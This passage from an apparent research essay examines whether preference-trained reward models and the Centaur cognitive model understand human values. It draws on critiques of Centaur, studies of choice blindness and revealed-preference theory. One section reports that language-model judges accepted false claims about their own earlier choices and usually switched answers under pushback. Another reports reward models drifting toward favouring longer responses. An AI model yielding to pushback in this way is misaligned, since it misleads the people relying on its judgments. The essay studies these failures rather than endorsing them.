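Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of them when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand the instructions. But they found that every alteration made its predictions worse.

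The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do next, and the record shows that the participant isn't pressing J every time. A person asked to continue that record would ignore the instruction too. Deleting the instructions also leaves a lot of information, since people can often work out the rules of a game by watching someone play it. The third test provides stronger evidence, because a bare string of letters doesn't show what the person was choosing between.

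Binz and colleagues reported similar evidence in the original paper. For two experiments, they had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the person's other choices. Centaur then did only about as well as the specialised models, so its advantage in those experiments came from seeing the other choices.

A person's past choices are evidence of what that person wants, so using them isn't a mistake in itself. The criticism that a model is taking a shortcut is serious only if the model uses past choices and ignores the options the person was choosing between. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) extends the use of past choices by modelling individuals across different tasks, with data from about 600 people. It predicts better than Centaur in all 13 settings tested, by up to 0.08.

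Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text in stages, across 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − loss before removal)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the model's loss is zero and 0 if it does only as well as guessing. Without the instructions, R was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the past choices left, R was −0.26.

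A model that relied only on past choices would have scored almost as well without the details, so the drop is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But it probably exaggerates how much the models relied on those details. A forecaster who lacks information can still get an R of 0 by guessing. Scores below 0 mean the models were confidently wrong, presumably because they had never seen text like this. Oh and Gobet also didn't run these tests on Centaur itself.

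Eight of their models scored almost the same on familiar experiments, between 0.509 and 0.537, but ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 new experiments. So an accuracy score on familiar tasks may not show how much models differ on new ones.

### Predicting a person's next choice and acting like a person

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur behaves like a participant when it works through an experiment on its own. This differs from predicting a real participant's next choice, where the model sees what the person did up to that point.

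Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays more often until the odds reverse halfway through, and the player notices and switches once. The rule "they will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But it misses the switch, which is the choice the experiment was designed to study, and a simulated player who follows the rule never switches.

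Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a task of this kind, it predicted choices better than Llama did, though the choices came from a standard learning model rather than from people. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted less to the reversal, and in some runs it never adapted.

The second test was the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they find. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result on the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two results give different impressions of how Centaur explores, but they may be compatible,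 because a model can earn a human-like reward without adjusting to the number of turns left.

The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players must discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialised model beat it at prediction and simulation. That model had the advantage of being fitted to data from other participants in the same study.

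Reward models face a similar change of conditions when developers go from testing their accuracy to using them in RLHF.

### A model without a theory

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it didn't work like a human mind. Bowers had made the same complaint about image recognition. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) recounts that many researchers assumed neural networks recognise objects the way people do because they are about as good at it, and that Bowers and colleagues found the evidence for this similarity remarkably weak.

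They also object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when experimenters make simple changes to a task. O'Grady (2025), reporting on the dispute for *Science*, mentions critics who found that it could recall far more digits and respond much faster than people can. But Binz and colleagues found that people were slower on choices where Centaur's predictions were more uncertain, and that its uncertainty tracked their response times better than that of Llama or the specialised models. So a model can carry information about how hard a choice is for people without having the same difficulty.

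*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but the method behind Centaur could fit data like that as readily as real data. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent with only 35%. This shows that the finished model has picked up something particular to humans, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the same method would have learned from different data.

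In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models a description of how rewards work in the two-step task. Without any fine-tuning, the models fit human choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is only rough because the researchers had to estimate the fit by sampling answers. But if it holds, a good fit on this task can't be a sign of anything unique to Centaur.

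In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Orr and colleagues add that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments, which is to read the beginning of a story about a participant and continue it. I think this is right, and it's a fair reason to doubt that Centaur models the mind. It is less of a problem for value understanding, which requires knowing what people would prefer but doesn't require going through the same mental steps.

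Some of Binz's statements partly support the critics. Orr and colleagues note that the 2024 preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version softened this claim. The published paper describes turning the model into a theory as the next step. When it came out, Binz said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Binz and others have since built a larger dataset, Psych-201. Oh and Gobet cite this group's finding that post-training, the stage of development that includes RLHF, makes language models' choices less like people's.

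### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

It is hard to tell whether Centaur has grasped why people choose as they do, because nobody has a complete theory of human choice to compare it with. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines planetary motion, where the underlying theory is known. Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns, but only Newton's laws explained them and could be applied to other problems. The researchers tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's laws.

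They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

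The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one sample's formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the task was feasible.

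The researchers also devised a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways and not others when it has few examples to go on. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a theory and list what matters according to it. This is the "state". For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
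3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their answers.
5. Check whether inputs with the same or similar states get similar answers, and whether inputs with different states get different ones.

When there is a fixed set of states and each answer is yes or no, the last step gives two numbers:

respecting state = P(same answer, given the same state)

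distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer, given different states)

A model needs to do well on both, since one that always answered yes would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The researchers rescale the results so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means a perfect score.

The orbit model did badly on the version of the probe for continuous quantities. Models trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces, also did badly on the probe. A transformer's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to treat different positions alike if those positions allowed the same next moves. Information about the legal next moves is enough to predict one,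 but not to work out, say, who has more pieces on the board.

A reward model could likewise keep only the distinctions that help it predict labels. It might treat a true answer and a confident false one alike if judges seldom noticed the difference. Researchers could test for this with a similar probe, fine-tuning copies of the model on small tasks that depend on whether an answer is true. Choosing what to test for would be difficult, because there is no agreed list of everything that matters to people. The probe also measures what a model learns easily from a few examples, so a poor result doesn't prove that the relevant information is missing.

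### The case for putting prediction first

*Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (Yarkoni and Westfall, 2017) argues that psychology has paid too little attention to prediction, producing many intricate theories of what causes behaviour but little evidence that they can predict it. Researchers often fit a theory to a set of data and report how well it fits the same data. With enough flexibility, they can fit the noise along with any real pattern, and the theory then fails on new people. Testing on held-out data, as AI developers do, guards against this.

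Yarkoni and Westfall accept that prediction and explanation can conflict. With limited data, a simple but false model may predict better than a more complicated true one, whose parameters are hard to estimate. They still expect that focusing more on prediction will lead to better explanations in the long run. The experiment with the four experts partly supports this view, since the researchers might have stopped at the tie-breaking rule without an accurate model as a benchmark.

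In *Integrating Explanation and Prediction in Computational Social Science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) propose combining the two approaches. They point out that most predictive work tests a model on more data from the same source, while most explanatory work estimates the effect of one factor without checking how much of the outcome it accounts for. They recommend more "integrative modelling", which means predicting outcomes in situations that have changed, including when someone has intervened. A reward model would need to do much the same to show that it understands values. Centaur's tests with magic carpets and a third slot machine are only a modest step in this direction, because neither changes people's reasons for choosing.

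### How people infer what others want

Even small children consider the available options when they infer from someone's choices what that person likes. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed preschoolers someone taking five toys of the same type out of a box. For some children, the box contained only that type, while for others the type made up 18% of the toys. The children were more likely to conclude that the person liked that type when it was rare in the box. Infants of 20 months also took account of what else was in the box.

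This makes sense because picking one type of toy repeatedly is stronger evidence of a preference when that type is rarer. If a type makes up 18% of a large box, someone who picks at random has about a 0.02% chance of getting it five times in a row. Someone who wants only that type will always get five. The five picks are therefore about 5,300 times as likely if the person has the preference as they are if the person picks at random. If the type makes up half the box, they are 32 times as likely. If the box contains nothing else, the picks are no evidence of a preference.

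A model that learned only "this person takes ducks" would correctly predict the next choice from the same box in all three cases. It would make mistakes when someone who had only had ducks to choose from was offered a box that also contained frogs.

Reward models use more information than this, because they are trained on the rejected response as well as the chosen one. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found that a standard economic model of choice, closely related to Bradley-Terry, matches the inferences children make in experiments like this one. In the children's case, the model assigns scores to kinds of toy that a person might like, whereas a reward model can base its scores on any pattern in the text.

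Adults also take into account what a person believes and how much effort a choice would cost. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, explain such inferences by supposing that we work backwards from behaviour. We imagine how a sensible person would act if they had a certain goal, and then ask which goal best accounts for what we saw:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal)

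*Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (2017), a later study with Jara-Ettinger, showed people a hungry student looking for lunch. The student walks past a Korean food truck to see what is parked behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers infer that the student's favourite is a third truck, the Mexican one, which isn't there that day. Someone who looked only at the final choice would conclude that the student likes Korean food best, and would predict the wrong choice on a day when all three trucks were there.

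Inverse planning gets this right because it includes the student's reasons for walking round the building. But the researchers had to supply the list of possible goals and assume that the student acts fairly sensibly on them. It is easy to list the goals when there are three food trucks, and much harder to list the reasons someone might prefer one page of text to another.

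## What lies behind a preference, and can people say what it is?

Observers of the student looking for lunch assumed that the student had a favourite truck and chose accordingly. Many economists have tried to avoid such assumptions by treating a preference as a pattern in what someone chooses and leaving the reasons to psychologists. If a preference is only that pattern, there is nothing more to understand once a reward model can predict every choice. Otherwise, developers need a way to find out what else a preference involves, and asking people may not work.

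### Patterns in choices or states of mind

The theory of revealed preference goes back to work by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. On this view, "Ann prefers tea to coffee" means that she takes tea when she could have either. If her choices are consistent enough, economists can summarise them as a ranking of all the options, or as a utility function that gives higher numbers to the options she would choose. The ranking needn't correspond to anything in her mind.

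In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical view they called "mindless economics": economists should test theories only against people's choices, and two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. By that standard, two reward models that agreed on every possible comparison could not differ in what they understood.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposing view, mentalism, on which preferences are real states of mind that cause choices. They point out that economists can use choices as their only evidence without holding that nothing lies behind them, just as archaeologists dig up pots but form theories about how people lived. Nearly every economic theory of choice refers to something that functions as a preference or a belief, and scientists normally accept that the things their best theories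 refer to exist, as physicists do with electrons. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose view they discuss, thinks the comparison with electrons understates the case, because beliefs and desires are as much a part of everyday reality as tables and chairs.

When someone's choices fit a single ranking, the dispute makes little practical difference, because the ranking and the choices carry the same information. It matters more when the choices don't seem to fit any ranking.

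### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest at a dinner table with one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she decides to behave decently and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

No ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, because she turns down an apple in the first and takes one in the second. Her choices violate contraction consistency, which requires a person who picks an option from a larger set to pick it again from any smaller set that still contains it. They make sense to anyone who knows that she is being polite, but an economist who knew only the choices might conclude that she was confused. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

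A defender of revealed preference can count taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different options. A single ranking then fits, with one of two apples first, nothing second and the last apple third. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need a limited form of mentalism to describe an agent's options, but argues that they can still treat the preference itself as a matter of behaviour.

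Redescription removes the inconsistency, but the guest's two choices don't show which redescription is right. We could also separate the cases by the weight of the basket or by who is watching. With enough distinctions, every choice becomes the only one of its kind, and any behaviour fits some ranking. We have to know or guess the guest's reason to pick the distinction that matters to her.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, turn this into a formal theory. A person sees each option as a bundle of properties, cares about only some of them, and chooses the option whose bundle she ranks highest. Suppose our guest cares about having an apple and being polite. She ranks taking an apple politely first, being polite without an apple second, and taking an apple rudely last. She therefore takes an apple when two are left but not when only one is, because taking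 the last one would be rude.

If the host then mentions a whole crate of apples in the kitchen, someone who had fitted the rule "she takes an apple if there are at least two in the basket" would still expect her to leave the last one, while someone who knew her reason would expect her to take it, because doing so is no longer rude. Dietrich and List argue that a ranking of familiar options helps little with new ones, whereas properties can recombine in ways nobody has yet observed. An explanation with no psychological basis may fit past choices by coincidence, and is then more likely to fail in a new setting. Even a good explanation depends on the range of choices it was drawn from. If none of them involved luxury goods, we can't know whether luxury changes what the person cares about.

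A reward model can score a response it has never seen, so it must rely on some properties of the responses. In that respect it is closer to this theory than to a bare ranking of options, but the properties it relies on may be more like the number of apples in the basket than like politeness.

### Preferences built from values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI developers have inherited economists' habit of starting from preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that records only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Concepts such as helpfulness, humour and health are "thick" because they describe something as well as evaluating it.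 To judge whether an answer is helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer brought them closer to doing it.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. People evaluate the options under each concept separately, weigh those evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then act. The weighing can fail when, for example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to call either option better, yet not think the two are equally good. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives every option a number, so it must treat one as better or both as equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the milder case of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. The choice doesn't show whether this person preferred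 Lisbon or had no preference and had to go somewhere.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preference data mix people's values with impulses, addictions and fads. Someone may put a career before relationships out of ambition or under pressure from others, and the choice looks the same either way. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would represent why people value things and how their values support one another. Such a model might record that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible. If a user asked for help with their health, an assistant built this way might find out that they want vitality and joy more than a longer life. The proposal is still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, and has few working examples.

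### The case for keeping to preferences

One practical argument for using preferences is that data on choices are abundant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* predicts that developers will keep using them for that reason, despite the paper's criticisms. A single score for each response is also compact and easy to apply to new text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

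Relying on preferences also seems to spare developers from having to separate values from fads and social pressure, which a company might do badly. Edelman and colleagues reply that nobody really avoids such judgments. Economists who leave out choices made under addiction rely on a view about which choices count. Even deciding what to ask takes some theory of value. To find out whether someone has integrity, one might ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but only a person with some idea of what integrity is would think of that question.

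Critics of revealed preference object that if preferring tea just is choosing it, then "she chose tea because she prefers it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations work by unifying many cases under one pattern, much as Kitcher held. A preference ranking can unify many choices in this way, but so can the rule that people choose the longer answer.

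Reasons are harder to collect than choices. Developers would mostly have to ask people for them, and psychologists have found that people sometimes give reasons that can't have been the real ones.

### Stockings and photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, people explaining a choice rely on general ideas about why anyone would choose such a thing.

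People don't always favour the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists experiments with pens, chairs, chewing gum and other goods in which people favoured the middle. A more serious limitation is that the stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to report. The study shows that people will supply a reason when they have none, but not that they would be wrong about why they prefer a warm coat to a thin one.

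Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and that some gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson's team called this choice blindness. It was weaker for moral and political opinions, where people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

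### Swapped answers in AI annotation

Wu applied the method to the kind of work that produces preference datasets. Fifty people recruited through an online platform each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from the early Anthropic dataset. For half of the comparisons, Wu then showed them the response they had chosen on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

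Participants failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which wrongly states that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate".

However, such fluent defences of the wrong answer were not typical. Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications and then checked the results by hand.

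| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the response swapped in | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

People gave reasons for their original choice more often than they made up reasons for the other one, even with the wrong response in front of them. They probably remembered what they had liked and didn't read the page closely. This suggests that people have some access to their reasons. The vague comments, such as "Good response. I like it", may well have been sincere, but they don't show what the person valued.

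The experiment shows that a sentence written after a choice can be poor evidence of why someone made it. It also suggests that many of the preferences were weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the swap came after the choice. Ordinary annotation has no swap, so the label would record what the person picked. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps at some point. Annotation platforms often keep both responses in view, which would make a swap easier to spot.

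Language models are an obvious substitute for human judges, so Wu tested 15 of them. Each model chose a response and explained why, and the next message thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The test was easy because each model's explanation was still in the conversation. When the models gave a choice without an explanation, four accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models stayed near zero.

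In a separate condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The typical model then switched about 91% of the time, which makes it a poor guide to the reasons behind its preferences.

### What unstable labels do to a reward model

If judges have no firm preference on some pairs, their labels for those pairs will be partly random. To see how this affects a reward model, Wu randomly flipped a share of the labels in the Anthropic dataset, trained two small reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. Accuracy barely changed when few labels were flipped. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

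The margin, the average lead of preferred responses over rejected ones, shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model by the time 33% were.

A short calculation shows why accuracy and margin come apart. Suppose 90% of judges would choose A over B, and we flip a share s of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

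0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.9 − 0.8s

Flipping a fifth of the labels reduces the share favouring A from 90% to 74%. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will still score A higher, so its accuracy on the original labels doesn't change. But the gap between the two scores falls from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The model will rank A higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

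A model should be less confident when its labels are noisier, so a shrinking margin is not a fault in itself. It is more worrying that the models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information about which response was better, but the model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (a different measure from the other two figures, so not strictly comparable). When Wu used this model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, it did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

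The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the largest margins. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely on close pairs like these. But this test reversed every label on the close pairs, whereas judges with no real preference would presumably match about half of the original labels.

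Random errors are the easier problem because they cancel out as labels accumulate. Small changes in wording or layout can push many judges the same way, and those effects don't cancel out. Learning the judges' shared bias would raise a reward model's accuracy.

### Finding out without asking

Researchers can often learn what influences people's choices without asking for reasons. In conjoint analysis, a common method in market research, they describe each option by a few attributes, set each attribute at random, and record only what people choose. Because the attributes are combined at random, one that people don't care about won't seem to matter just because it tends to appear with one they do care about.

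Suppose we offer the woman with high blood pressure who asked about ibuprofen many pairs of answers. For each answer, one coin toss decides whether it contains the warning and another decides whether it is long or short. If only one answer has the warning, she always chooses it. Otherwise she picks at random. An answer with the warning is paired half the time with one that lacks it, and she always chooses the one with the warning. The rest of the time, both answers have the warning, and she chooses each half the time. So she chooses answers with the warning 75% of the time and answers without it 25% of the time, a difference of 50 points. She chooses long and short answers equally often. In a dataset where the longer answer nearly always had the warning, length would have seemed to matter almost as much as the warning.

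The stockings study used the same logic. Position had nothing to do with quality, so the researchers could tell that it affected shoppers' choices even though the shoppers denied it.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to test how well people know their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, which varied on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the ratings.

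People were generally good at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, though only 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who heard about the studies of homes had predicted 0.44. About half of the participants in those studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for better guesses, were less accurate than the participant, so people probably weren't just working out their reasons from their own behaviour. They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% identified the right method.

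These results seem to conflict with those from the stockings and the swapped answers, which may be because the tasks were very different. In Morris and colleagues' studies, the options really differed, participants could see the attributes on the screen, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. A judge comparing two pages of prose has no list of attributes to consult. People may be fairly good at reporting deliberate trade-offs between things they can name, and much worse when the differences are slight. If so, the explanations in a preference dataset are probably most trustworthy where the preference is strong.

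Randomised designs have limits too. Researchers must choose in advance which attributes to vary, so they may leave out the one that matters. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the judges love jokes in an answer and the other half hate them just as strongly, jokes will seem to have no effect.

More fundamentally, these designs find the causes of a choice, and not every cause is a reason. The shoppers chose stockings partly because they were on the right, but nobody wanted them for that reason. A model that learned the effect of position would have learned something true about how people choose, but nothing about what they value in stockings. To tell reasons from other causes, we may have to ask people whether they would stand by their choice once they knew what had affected it.

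### When there is no settled reason

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct preferences when asked for them, instead of looking them up in memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite this work, emphasise that people build preferences out of values they already hold, while Wu, who also cites it, emphasises that the way people are asked helps determine which preference they construct.

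The difference affects what a model could learn. Suppose a man who has never thought about letters of condolence has to say which of two is better. He might decide that the first is kinder, and that kindness matters more here than elegance. He formed this preference on the spot from values he already held, so a model that had learned those values could have predicted it. Or he might favour whichever letter he read last and then find something nice to say about it. In that case his values don't explain the choice, and a model that attributed it to his love of plain language would be wrong, however well that explanation fitted the label.

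In the second case, the correct answer to a what-if question is that he would have chosen the other letter if he had read them in the other order. A model that understands human values should recognise that he has no real preference between the letters and give them nearly equal scores. Doing so won't improve its accuracy, because any model will get about half of such labels right if the order of reading is random and the model can't see it. Nearly equal scores are also ambiguous, since they could just as well mean that people are divided, with strong feelings on both sides.

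People can't be making up all their preferences on the spot. When judges usually agree about which response is less harmful, as they did in MultiPref, a shared reason is the more likely explanation. But for any given dataset, it is usually unclear how many labels have a settled reason behind them. One way to find out would be to have the same people judge the same pairs again some weeks later, with the order and wording changed. Wu leaves testing repeated judgments to future work.

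Even a preference made up on the spot can last. In later choice-blindness experiments, people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to favour that face when they chose again. When researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, those people changed how they intended to vote. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through using AI systems. A developer who checks only whether a system satisfies the preferences people express can't tell whether it respects what they want or has changed it. If millions of people grew used to one chatbot's style and came to like it, a reward model that favoured that style would become more accurate without learning anything new about why people prefer what they do.

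## Can different values produce the same choices?

Labels are hard to interpret when preferences are weak or shifting, but they can also be hard to interpret when preferences are firm. Even if people know exactly what they want, developers can collect unlimited labels, and a reward model predicts every choice, the model may still be wrong about what people want, because different values could have led to the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing.

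### What unlimited labels would settle

A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. If several rewards would produce exactly the same data, the reward is only partially identifiable, and more of the same data won't distinguish between them.

The Bradley-Terry model has an ambiguity of this sort because its scores have no natural zero. Judges compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the predicted choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many rewards therefore fit the labels equally well, and that fixing the score of one reference response removes the ambiguity. The ambiguity matters little for deciding which of two responses is better, but it does matter for comparing scores across prompts.

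*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what comparisons leave undetermined about rewards when a task has several steps. Judges compare two trajectories, or records of what an agent did and what happened, such as two trips by a delivery robot. Each step earns a reward, and the trajectory's return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually counting slightly less. The chance that a judge prefers one trajectory depends on the difference between the two returns, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

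If judges compare only whole trips, their choices don't show how the reward is spread over the steps. Suppose every trip passes a halfway point once. One person gives the robot ten points for arriving, while another gives it five for reaching the halfway point and five for arriving. They rank all completed trips in the same way, although only the second person cares about the halfway point. In general, we can change the reward for each step to

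new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function of the robot's situation that is zero at the end and has the same value at every starting point. The added terms cancel along the way, so every trip's return changes by the same amount.

Comparing parts of trips would distinguish the two people. A trip that breaks down just after the halfway point is worth five points to one of them and nothing to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges compare all possible fragments, the probabilities of their choices determine the reward for every step that could happen.

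To distinguish some rewards, judges have to compare fragments of different lengths. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, so it should reach the goal quickly. If we add two points to every step, the agent gains a point each time and should never reach the goal. Judges who compared only fragments of equal length would make the same choices under both rewards, because the added points would raise both fragments' totals equally.

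### Why judges' mistakes are informative

These proofs rely on judges sometimes choosing the worse option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges make fewer errors the more one response is better than the other, so we can work out the size of the difference from the error rate. A judge who never made mistakes would choose the better response every time, however small the difference, so we would learn the order of the responses but not how far apart they are.

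Knox and colleagues give an example in which knowing the order of outcomes isn't enough to determine the best choice. An agent can play safe and get zero points, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing takes away 10 points. If winning is worth 11, the gamble gains half a point on average and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble loses half a point on average and the agent should play safe. But in both cases, a judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last.

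If the judge made errors at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts, we could in principle tell the two rewards apart. The judge would prefer playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning were worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. No ordinary preference dataset repeats one comparison enough times to reveal this difference.

The errors would also have to follow the assumed pattern. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers cases where people's judgments vary more for some responses than for others. Comparisons alone then can't determine both the average value of a response and the spread of opinion about it, because doubling all the values and spreads leaves every prediction the same. To resolve this, the paper proposes also collecting data on how likely each response is to meet two fixed standards.

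### Judging the outcome or the decision

Developers usually assume that judges add up the rewards in what they see. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available at the time:

regret = value of the best action − value of the action taken

Both values are averages over possible outcomes, so bad luck doesn't count against a good decision. In the gambling example, the two ways of judging give different rankings.

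| | Winning is worth 11 | Winning is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the gamble | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | Gamble | Play safe |
| Ranking by summed reward | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

A judge who goes by regret prefers a gamble worth taking to playing safe, even when the gamble loses, so we can identify the best action from her choices. Knox and colleagues prove that the best actions can be identified from regret-based preferences in general, with or without errors in the judgments. Only the best actions have zero regret, so they are the ones found in the top-ranked fragments.

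To find out how people judge, they recruited participants online to compare fragments of a delivery game. Regret predicted the participants' choices better than summed reward did. Another of their examples suggests why. One car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The second car has the lower summed reward because of the scrape, but most people would probably say it did better.

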